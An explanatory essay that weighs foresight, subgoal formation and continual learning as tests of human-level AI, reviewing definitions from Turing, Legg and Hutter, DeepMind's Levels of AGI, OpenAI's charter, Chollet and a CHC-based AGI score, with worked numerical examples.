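# Foresight, subgoals and continual learning as tests of human-level intelligence

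## The question and the terms it uses

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a machine has human-level intelligence if it is as capable as people at the things people do by thinking. Researchers have argued for more than seventy years about what would show that a machine has reached this level. Many current answers compare machines with people on three abilities: looking ahead, breaking a goal into smaller goals, and retaining what they learn from experience.

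Ordinary work shows why people choose these abilities as tests. A new editor at a small video company makes some poor cuts in the first weeks, hears what the boss dislikes, notices which clips do well, and is still improving after six months. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel wanted AI to learn on the job in the same way. He spent probably more than a hundred hours building small tools out of language models to tidy transcripts and pick clips, and rated the results five out of ten. The models' suggestions improved within a session after he rewrote their bad paragraphs and pasted in the rewrites, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. Yet a month after he published this, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI did something very few editors could, each solving five of the six problems at the International Mathematical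 Olympiad.

### How a language model is trained and used

A language model is a large network of simple processing units, joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. The weights store what the model learned in training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers train a model in two main stages. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples. For text, the task is to predict the next word, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the prediction slightly better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with narrower sets of examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as the right answer to a sum.

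Then the model goes into use, and from that point the weights normally stay fixed. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In symbols, each step draws from

p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ; θ)

where the x's are the tokens so far and θ stands for all the weights. Apart from luck in the draw, only two things can change what comes out: the weights and the tokens.

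The tokens have to fit into the context window, the limited amount of input a model can take into account at one time. When a model gets better at a task because of what is in that window, with no change to θ, researchers call it in-context learning. The online primer *Context Engineering* connects this idea with a 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues. Patel's good sessions were in-context learning, because his rewritten paragraphs were among the x's, and a new session began without them and with the same θ. Developers sometimes release updated weights, but they choose when to do so and what material to use. Such an update changes the model for everybody, which is different from what one editor learns during six months in one job.

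A very large window would not simply solve this. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a 2025 guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes "context rot", in which a model retrieves any one token less accurately as the window holds more of them. The guide attributes this partly to the network's design, which relates every token to every other. This makes n² pairs for n tokens, so doubling the text quadruples the number of pairs.

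### Agents and harnesses

Most people in this debate are talking about agents rather than models alone, but they define "agent" quite differently. Anthropic defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model), which even a fairly poor system could satisfy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a more demanding definition, in which an agent makes plans to achieve goals and adapts over many steps with uncertain outcomes, with little or no human oversight. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's definition is more demanding still. He thinks of an agent as an employee or intern one would hire, which Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, noted differs from his own definition. Under the Singapore definition, a system that cannot plan is not an agent, so anyone who complains that agents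 can't plan must be using the word in another sense.

A harness, sometimes called scaffolding, is the software that turns a model into an agent. It controls what information the model receives and retains, and which tools it can use. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the harness as the loop that calls the model and routes its tool requests to the right place. The harness also has to provide continuity between sessions because, as Anthropic put it in a line quoted by VentureBeat, "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." One method is compaction, in which the model summarises a nearly full context window and the harness opens a new one containing the summary. Another is to have the model write notes to a file, which the harness can load later. When Anthropic set Claude to play a Pokémon game, the agent kept tallies over thousands of steps, maps of the places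 it had explored, and notes on which attacks worked against which opponents. After each reset, the notes went back into the context and the agent continued playing.

Patel thinks this falls well short of learning from experience. He compares it to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away when she makes a mistake, and writing down what went wrong. The next student then has to play from the written instructions. He also reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it. The Pokémon notes are evidence against his view, at least for knowledge that is easy to put into words, such as which attack beats which opponent. Written instructions mostly can't convey how to hold one's lips on a mouthpiece. The Claude Code and Pokémon cases are both anecdotes from 2025,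 so they are more useful for understanding the dispute than for settling it.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model or its harness deserves credit for a result. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, including built-in tools, because outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They acknowledge an awkward result, which is that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A harness can also hold a model back. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as its context window filled up, so they added resets to the harness to correct this. The next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, did not have this problem, and the resets were no longer useful. A new model's score in an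 old harness may therefore reflect the limits of the earlier model.

### Human-level, human-like, and able to learn

Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, distinguish two terms that people often use interchangeably: human-like intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, and human-level intelligence, which achieves results comparable to ours. Neither implies the other. A chess program can beat every living player by a search that no person could carry out, and a program that copies the organisation of human memory might do worse than a child. They care mainly about the human-like kind, because they think a definition based on results gives engineers no guidance about what to build. That may well be right as advice to engineers, but it doesn't show that a machine that achieves human-level results lacks human-level intelligence.

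"Human-level" is an incomplete description without the ability being measured, the people used for comparison and the conditions. For example, a model with fixed weights and excellent notes could in principle be human-level at learning an office job within a year, compared with ordinary new recruits, while learning it through a process unlike anything in a human brain.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu also distinguish what someone knows from the capacity to acquire and use knowledge. Nobody thinks a competent adult is unintelligent for failing questions on a subject she has never studied. They argue that a test score reflects both capacity and exposure. A system may fail because it lacks the capacity or because the material was missing from its training, and it may pass only because the material was there. This is a strong objection to exams whose questions circulate on the internet, but a much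 weaker one to tasks that a tester has newly invented, since nobody has been exposed to them. On her first day, the editor probably knows less about video software than the model does, but Patel still hires her because of what she will learn.

### From Turing's test to "AGI"

The best-known standard of machine intelligence is based only on results. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden man and woman and has to say which is which. A machine then replaces one of them, and the question becomes whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing considered the objection that a machine might fail because it thinks very differently from a person. He called this objection very strong, but replied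 that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 games of up to five minutes, each with one human and one machine witness. Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Without that persona the figure was 36%, which still meets Turing's forecast because interrogators were right only 64% of the time. This threshold is low, since even ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, fooled interrogators in 23% of its games, seven points short of the 30% required.

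Longer conversations may be harder to fake. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) removed the time limit, and only one participant misidentified the language model. They used an older model, GPT-4, so the longer conversations may not fully explain the result. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to cause trouble. In 36 games, judges gave 17 correct verdicts and 16 wrong ones, and were undecided in 3. That is too few games to rule out modest skill among the judges, but great skill is unlikely.

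The first known use of the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) came much later, in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about future arms races. Gubrud used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can be used wherever industrial or military operations would otherwise need a human intelligence. The term referred to a system's level of intelligence, and Gubrud added that such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious.

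Few people noticed Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that in 2002 or so he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI". He knew the title would annoy people, so he asked friends for a better one, and Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". (Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date this to 2001.) Goertzel heard of Gubrud's paper only years afterwards. Unlike Gubrud's description of AGI, the book's explicitly included the ability to learn to solve problems that the systems "didn't know about at the time of their creation".

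The meaning of "AGI" has drifted since then. Musser wrote *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* in September 2026, after OpenAI suggested that AGI might have arrived with its model Astra. He observes that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, and that by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. He also distinguishes how general a system is from how capable it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

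### Why these three abilities

These definitions are provisional. Foresight is representing possible future situations and using them to guide present actions. A subgoal is a state that someone pursues because reaching it helps them reach a further goal. Continual learning is gaining and keeping new knowledge and skills from ongoing experience, without losing old ones.

Foresight, subgoals and continual learning all concern action over time, which a session of questions and answers barely tests. Under Turing's rules, "the interrogator cannot demand practical demonstrations". One of his sample questions is a chess problem that requires foresight, but the answer is mate in one move. An interrogator can ask a witness how to open a restaurant and get an excellent plan, but she can't find out whether the witness would notice in the third month that the plan was failing, or would do better with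 a second restaurant. In the games that Jones and Bergen ran, the median conversation was eight messages long, and interrogators made small talk in 61% of them.

Turing's scheme did include learning, but before the test. He proposed building a program like a child's mind, which he compared to a notebook with "lots of blank sheets", and educating it, partly by rewards and punishments, until it was fit to play the imitation game. Present-day training follows roughly the same order, and the complaint about fixed weights is that the machine stops learning once training ends.

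Specialists outside the argument about AGI single out the same abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* named long-term planning as a weakness of AI systems, based on evidence from 2025 that is of little use for judging the newest ones, and described lasting memory and continuous learning from users as a key area of development. Burnell and colleagues include learning, memory and planning in their list of ten human mental faculties. They hypothesise that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. This is a cautious claim, because many people also cannot do some tasks that most people can, and nobody concludes from this that their intelligence is below the human level.

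The two questions are whether foresight, forming subgoals and continual learning are necessary for human-level intelligence, and whether together they are sufficient. If they are necessary, a system that lacks any one of them is below human level, however many Olympiad problems it solves. If they are sufficient, a system that matches people in all three has reached human level, even if it fails at something else.

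## Definitions by performance, paid work and speed of learning

Whether human-level intelligence requires foresight, subgoals or continual learning depends on how one defines intelligence. Some definitions are based on how well a system performs over a wide range of tasks, others on the paid work it can do, and others on how little it needs in order to learn something new. A system can do very well by one of these measures and badly by another.

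### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI a few years earlier, also helped to produce the most abstract of these definitions. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and condensed them into one sentence, in which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the sentence into a formula:

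Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action based on the agent's past observations, rewards and actions. After each action, the environment, μ, returns an observation and a numerical reward. The rewards define the goal, so it has no separate symbol. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. This cap keeps the totals finite without requiring a choice of how far ahead the agent should look.

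K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting so that an agent that follows Occam's razor, and so prefers simple explanations, would do well on average. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it earns reward in only one, fairly complex environment. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward would score higher.

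Foresight raises an agent's score in environments where planning ahead brings more reward. One of their examples is a playground slide. In cycle k, resting at the bottom earns 2^(−k−4), climbing earns nothing, and sliding down earns 2^(−k). An agent that climbs in one cycle slides down in the next. Over the first two cycles, resting twice earns 1/32 + 1/64, or 3/64, while climbing and sliding earns 1/4, more than five times as much. An agent that considers only its next reward stays at the bottom, apart from occasional random moves, while one that adds up its next two expected rewards climbs.

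Legg and Hutter discuss a statement by 52 experts that lists planning and learning from experience among the components of intelligence. They agree that anyone who lacked one of these would cope with fewer environments, but they regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities and leave open which ones produce it. An agent without foresight therefore earns less reward on the slide and in many similar environments. This lowers its score but does not disqualify it, and it may make up the difference in other environments.

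Subgoals don't appear in the formula. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter calls AIXI, considers every possible future, weighs each by its probability and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No real machine could run it. AIXI doesn't need subgoals, because they are mostly a way for a limited mind to avoid considering everything. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave limits on computation out of their definition, remarking that nobody would rank a rat with human abilities above a human just because its brain was smaller.

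Learning matters more, since an agent that quickly learns how an environment behaves collects more reward there. How the agent learns makes no difference. Because π takes the whole history as its input, a network whose weights never change can still learn if it receives that history. In these terms, the problem with a language model is that its context window limits how much of the history it receives.

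Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, doesn't specify a human level of intelligence. They expect people to do well in very simple environments, but they don't know how people would do in complex ones, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might score higher. Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for an arbitrary environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build a practical substitute. The original measure is now used mainly to define progress in AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, equates progress with a rise in an agent's hypothetical Legg-Hutter score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason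 for the measure's weights.

The weights also depend on the reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used to measure program length. Changing the machine alters every program's length by at most a constant, and Legg and Hutter expect little effect on highly intelligent agents as long as the machine is simple. But the constant can be arbitrarily large, and the survey "What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?" (2025) points out that a suitable choice of machine makes any agent optimal. A ranking by Υ therefore reflects somebody's choice about which environments count as simple. Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid this kind of choice, which resembles an examiner's choice of questions.

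### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI*, Morris (2023) and seven co-authors at Google DeepMind, including Legg, compared machines with people. Their grid has columns for narrow and general systems, and rows for levels of performance. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the levels, an Emerging system is about equal to an unskilled person, a Competent one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert the 90th and a Virtuoso the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everybody. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a narrow Virtuoso system. The chatbots of 2024 were general, but only Emerging. A Competent AGI has to reach the 50th percentile on most tasks, but can fail at others.

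The general column is for systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones (those that involve managing one's own thinking) such as learning new skills. Morris and her co-authors regard metacognitive abilities as prerequisites of generality, which is hard to reconcile with the rule about most tasks. If learning is one task among hundreds, a system could fail at it and still be a Competent AGI. But if learning is a prerequisite, that system doesn't belong in the general column, however well it does everything else. The second reading seems closer to what they meant, but the grid gives no minimum for how fast a system should learn or how long it should remember.

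Foresight and subgoals matter only where a task needs them. The group grades autonomy on a separate scale, so a system that relies on a person to lay out each step could in principle reach the same level as one that plans for itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) commends the precision of that choice, but finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs more specification and that there is no established procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks. Later proposals replace the single level with a profile of mental abilities. Burnell and colleagues present their profile as a continuation of this work, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) condenses its profile into a score from 0 to 100%.

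### Paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is attractive because customers and employers already judge work every day without a theory of intelligence. The words "highly autonomous" make foresight and subgoals part of the definition. If a manager has to divide a project into steps and check each one before the next can begin, the system is not highly autonomous, however well it does the steps. The definition includes no explicit requirement to learn.

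Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, adopt a similar definition but emphasise measurable task performance rather than the autonomous pursuit of goals. That leaves little reason to require foresight unless the tasks demand it. They also cite a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour only by 2116. The forecasts are out of date, but the 69-year gap still shows how much two definitions based on work can differ, because full automation requires employers to hand over the work as well as machines that can do it.

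The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early backer, had agreed in 2023 to treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. The figure had a commercial purpose, because reaching AGI would have limited Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology. It is a very poor measure of intelligence, since Alphabet made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly by selling advertising, and an AGI that its makers gave away would earn nothing. In October 2025 the two companies announced new terms, under which an independent panel of experts must verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Experts are probably a better guide than a profit figure, but they still need a definition of AGI.

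In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents more directly on paid work. They collected 240 finished projects, most bought from experienced freelancers, in 23 categories of work, including game development, architecture and data analysis. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest had taken over 100 hours and cost over $10,000. An agent receives the brief and the files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects in which at least two of the three evaluators think that the agent's work is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it.

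In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Many of the failures were mundane. Across the agents, nearly 18% of deliverables had corrupted or unusable files and nearly 36% were incomplete. Some agents submitted eight-second videos when the brief asked for eight minutes. But when evaluators compared two agents' work on the same project, they generally rated newer models above older ones, so 2.5% is a poor guide to what later agents can do.

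Scores on this test, whether high or low, are not good evidence about learning on the job, because the test gives an agent little opportunity to do it. Each project stands alone, and its brief and files contain all the information the work requires. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking to the client, working on a team, or doing work whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation. They had good practical reasons, but these are the jobs in which a worker finds out along the way what people want, or makes decisions whose consequences appear only later. The evaluators may have had more to learn than the agents. Mazeika and colleagues remark that judging the deliverables often required on-the-job learning, and they gave this work to people because automated systems could not yet do it.

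People can sometimes do a job well without learning while they do it. The freelancers whom Mazeika and colleagues recruited had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform. A designer with that much experience who gets a complete brief for a logo may finish it in two days and learn nothing of lasting use, because she did her learning beforehand, as a language model does. The new video editor in Patel's example has to learn on the job, because nobody could have written her a complete brief. Her boss may not know what he dislikes until he sees it, and the clips that do well this spring may do badly in the autumn. Other jobs fall in between, such as one that changes slowly enough for a developer to keep up by retraining the model twice a year.

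The charter's definition counts only the quality of the work, so it doesn't distinguish between these cases. It requires continual learning if most of the valuable work resembles the editor's job, but not if most of it resembles the logo. Which kind is more common is a question about the labour market more than about minds. The Remote Labor Index can't answer it, because it leaves out most of the work that resembles the editor's job.

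Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI that could do all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have the general skills to take on new jobs as they arose. They contrast it with electronic calculators, which took over the work of human calculators but could not do the other jobs those people retrained for. The argument is plausible, but it depends heavily on the condition "without overfitting". To find out whether developers had fitted a system to the existing jobs, one would have to give it new ones, which would test how well it learns or generalises.

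### Speed of learning

Fitting a system to its test is the problem from which Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, starts. He argues that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like at a given task, either with training data or by building in knowledge. When a person plays chess well we infer that she is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and she must have used some general ability to learn it. The inference fails for a chess program, whose skill may owe more to the intelligence of its programmers. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. Simplified, each task contributes

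value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average over the tasks. Value is how much we care about the task, and skill is the level the system has to reach. Priors are what the system already contains about the task before it starts, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while practising. Generalization difficulty is how far good behaviour in the test departs from the simplest behaviour that would have been perfect in practice, allowing for what the system contained at the start.

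Chollet expresses priors, experience and generalization difficulty as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. If the system already contains half of that program, its priors are 0.5. Priors and generalization difficulty can't exceed 1, but experience can, because a slow learner has to receive the same information many times.

One of Chollet's examples shows what he means by generalization difficulty. A program is given two points on a line, −0.75 with the label "false" and 0.15 with the label "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if the number is above zero", but this rule mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearest one would have got it right, since −0.1 is 0.25 away from the "true" point and 0.65 away from the "false" one. Storing the points wasn't necessary to fit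 the earlier data, but it helped with the new point. Chollet compares the short rule to a ten-year-old who has learned only what would have got her the most sweets so far, and who would be badly prepared for the rest of her life. Keeping information that may be useful later is a modest sort of foresight, in which the learner prepares for situations without necessarily picturing any of them. Subgoals have no separate place in his formula either.

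Chollet's theory covers learning new tasks but not remembering them. For simplicity, he has the system start each new task with only its built-in priors, so a system that forgot each task soon after learning it would score no lower. He notes that others could extend the definitions to lifelong learning.

He also separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces, which is frozen during the test. In his example, the procedure that trains a game-playing network is the intelligent system, and the finished network is its product. On this reading, a language model's intelligence belongs to its training process. But a model that picks up a new task from examples in its context window is also acquiring a skill, so it is reasonable to treat the model itself as the learner and ask how many examples it needs.

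Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet considers people the only workable frame of reference for intelligence. He thinks a fair comparison needs a machine that can learn the same range of tasks as a typical person, a fixed level of skill that both can reach, and similar prior knowledge. Whichever needs less experience to reach that level is then the more intelligent. The requirement of similar prior knowledge is hard to meet with a model trained on trillions of words. Chollet tried to get round this with ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that require only very basic knowledge of objects, numbers, geometry and goals. ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series, uses unfamiliar games.

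Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, want to drop AGI as a goal. They argue that human intelligence is not general. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, yet he is poor at chess by the standard of an ordinary computer program. On this view, people seem general to themselves because they can't see what they are unable to do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had objected that this line of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited amounts of all three.

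They then test the rival definitions for feasibility, consistency and whether anyone could assess them. They argue that OpenAI's definition can't be assessed because an evaluator would need an ever-growing list of jobs, and that Legg and Hutter's isn't feasible because no single method is best for every problem (the "no free lunch" theorem). The second objection looks weak because the theorem concerns averages that weight every possible problem equally, whereas Υ gives far more weight to simple environments. A scale can also be useful even if nothing ever reaches the top.

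The replacement that Goldfeder and colleagues propose, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. They recommend world models, which are internal representations of an environment, because a system can plan by using them to simulate the results of its actions. They therefore treat foresight as a promising means, but the definition doesn't require it. The definition also leaves out retention, and they accept that one specialised system might fold proteins while a different one folds laundry. No human would qualify, so the proposal is a poor test of human-level intelligence, whatever its merits as a research goal. It also has the problem of the endless list, because an evaluator still has to decide which new skills to time. Goldfeder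 and colleagues admit that they have not defined which tasks count as useful.

### The same score after 10 trials and after 10,000

Suppose two systems learn to edit video clips. Both end up producing acceptable work 90% of the time, but system A needs 10 trials to reach that level and system B needs 10,000. They get the same rating for this task on the Levels of AGI grid. If 90% is what the 90th percentile of skilled editors achieves, both are Experts, and A can rate higher only if the examiner also includes learning as a task.

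A scores higher than B on Legg and Hutter's measure, but the gap depends on how long the work lasts. Suppose an environment spreads a total reward of 1 evenly over a number of trials, and each system earns nothing until it has learned and 90% of the available reward after that. A takes 10 trials to learn and B takes 10,000. Over 20,000 trials, A earns 0.9 × 19,990/20,000, or just under 0.90, and B earns 0.45. Over a million trials, A earns 0.90 and B earns 0.89, so B's slow start hardly matters. Over 1,000 trials, B earns nothing because the work ends before it has learned.

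An employer might well prefer B. Suppose clients pay $200 a project, A costs $5 a project to run and B costs $1, and both can practise in a simulation at one cent a trial. B's 10,000 trials cost $100 and A's 10 trials cost ten cents, so B makes up the difference after 25 projects. If each trial instead spoils a real client's $200 project, training costs $2 million for B and $2,000 for A, and B needs almost 500,000 projects to catch up. Under the charter's definition, A and B rank equally in both cases once they have learned, because they do equally good work.

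A scores far higher than B under Chollet's definition. Suppose both systems have priors of 0.2, the generalization difficulty is 0.5, and value times skill equals 1. Suppose also that every trial contains 8% of the solution, which A absorbs at once and B has to receive repeatedly. A's experience is then 10 × 0.08 = 0.8, and its score is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. B's experience is 10,000 × 0.08 = 800, and its score is about 0.0006. These scores also depend on facts that can't be learned from the number of trials. If A's developers had built in 90% of the solution, the generalization difficulty could be no more than 0.1 and A's score would fall to about 0.1. If B's 10,000 trials had together contained only the information in A's ten, B would have scored the same as A.

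Goldfeder and colleagues care about time, so they might rank either A or B higher. B could run its 10,000 simulated trials in an hour while A waited a week for a person to comment on each of its ten trials.

Suppose A forgets everything at the end of each month, while B remembers. A has to relearn the job every month, which inconveniences its clients. But at ten trials a month, A would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to use as many trials as B needed to learn the job once.

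## Definitions by a profile of human mental abilities

A system that learns to edit video in ten trials but forgets how every month learns quickly and remembers poorly. A single intelligence score has to leave out one of these facts or combine the two. A cognitive profile scores each mental ability separately, much as a school report has separate marks for history and French. Psychologists have tested people this way for decades, and two groups of researchers have recently adapted the method to AGI. Both had to decide which abilities to include, and what to conclude about a machine that is excellent at nine of them and very poor at the tenth.

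### Factor analysis and the CHC list

Psychologists get their lists of abilities largely from factor analysis, a way of working out which tests measure the same thing. If several hundred people take a dozen tests, those who do well on one usually do well on the others, a pattern known as the positive manifold. Scores on some tests correlate more closely than others. People who know a lot of words also tend to know a lot of facts, but they are less reliably good at rotating shapes in their heads. A factor is an unobserved quantity that would explain why scores on a group of tests correlate.

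In the simplest case, a single factor F explains all the correlations:

score on test i = λᵢF + eᵢ

F and the scores are scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The loading, λᵢ, is how strongly test i depends on the factor, and eᵢ is everything peculiar to that test, including luck. If the e's are unrelated to F and to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so an analyst can calculate the loadings from the correlations. Suppose tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.56, tests 1 and 3 at 0.48, and tests 2 and 3 at 0.42. Then λ₁² = 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, so the first loading is 0.8, and the other two are 0.7 and 0.6. With a dozen tests, one factor usually fits badly, and the analyst adds more until the predicted correlations are close to the real ones. The factors tend to correlate too, so the analyst can repeat the procedure on them.

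Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, combines the results of about a century of such analyses. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) describes its three levels. General intelligence, or g, is at the top. Broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and processing speed are in the middle, and dozens of narrow ones, such as associative memory, are at the bottom. Nearly all the major IQ tests of the past thirty years follow this scheme.

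### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published with 32 co-authors in October 2025, turns the CHC list into a test for machines. Co-author Kevin McGrew helped develop the modern version of CHC theory. The paper defines AGI as a system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill in each. The test gives ten percentage points to each of ten broad abilities and divides those points among narrower tasks. A score of 100% means AGI. The test excludes physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, so the score is not meant to predict how much paid work a system could take over.

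| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition problem in algebra | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
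| Long-term memory storage | Reproduce a limerick two days later | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Pick out a shape after rotating it mentally | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out a passage against the clock | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 23 of those points came from mathematics, reasoning, hearing and vision. Neither model scored any points for long-term memory storage, the part of the test closest to continual learning.

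To test storage, an examiner shows the system some material and asks about it in a new session, with external tools such as internet search turned off. The questions come after the equivalent of 48 hours or a week of other experiences. Four of the ten points are for linking things: putting names to faces and voices, carrying out a procedure when given only its name, or remembering without a reminder that a user wants the Oxford comma. Three are for remembering the gist of something, such as the plot of a 3,000-word story or a conversation from the week before. The last three are for exact recall, for example of a phone number, a circuit diagram or a list of 10 to 20 words. On the word list, the system should name at least 90% of the words, and at least 90% of the words it names should be right. A system that remembered 80% would fall short, so a zero doesn't necessarily mean that the system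 retained nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues found, however, that GPT-4 and GPT-5 both lacked any appreciable storage.

Testing in a new session prevents a model from passing with its context window alone. Hendrycks and colleagues call using the context window in place of long-term memory a "capability contortion". They suggest that a real solution might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights in response to experience, though other researchers would accept notes in a file.

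In the paper's scoring, planning is worth one point out of a hundred. It is part of on-the-spot reasoning, and a system earns the point by scoring at least 90% on each of two existing benchmarks, one about rearranging blocks and the other about tasks such as fitting three cities into a two-week trip. GPT-5 earned the point. Forming subgoals and setting goals have no points of their own. Memory storage is worth ten points, so in principle a system that retained nothing could score at most 90%, while one that failed both planning benchmarks could still score 99%. Memory storage has more points because it corresponds to a broad ability in CHC theory and planning doesn't, not because anyone found it to be ten times as important. The paper names matching narrow abilities in the theory for deduction and induction, but none for planning.

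In August 2026 the project's own page for *A Definition of AGI* still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% score describes a model from August 2025 and is a poor guide to its successors. Adam Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, argued with Hiscott in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that ordinary engineering would probably close most of the gaps in ability, but that memory storage needed a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Such a model would need more than half the points for memory storage, since the other nine abilities add up to only 90%.

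### What a zero does to the total

*A Definition of AGI* admits the weakness of adding up: a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. Its authors therefore recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. People will still want a total, and there are several ways of calculating one. The average is the familiar one. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. The harmonic mean is ten divided by the sum of the reciprocals, 1/s. The strictest rule takes the lowest score and ignores the rest. Suppose a system has 100% in nine abilities and something less in the tenth:

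| Score in the tenth ability | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 9% | 1% |
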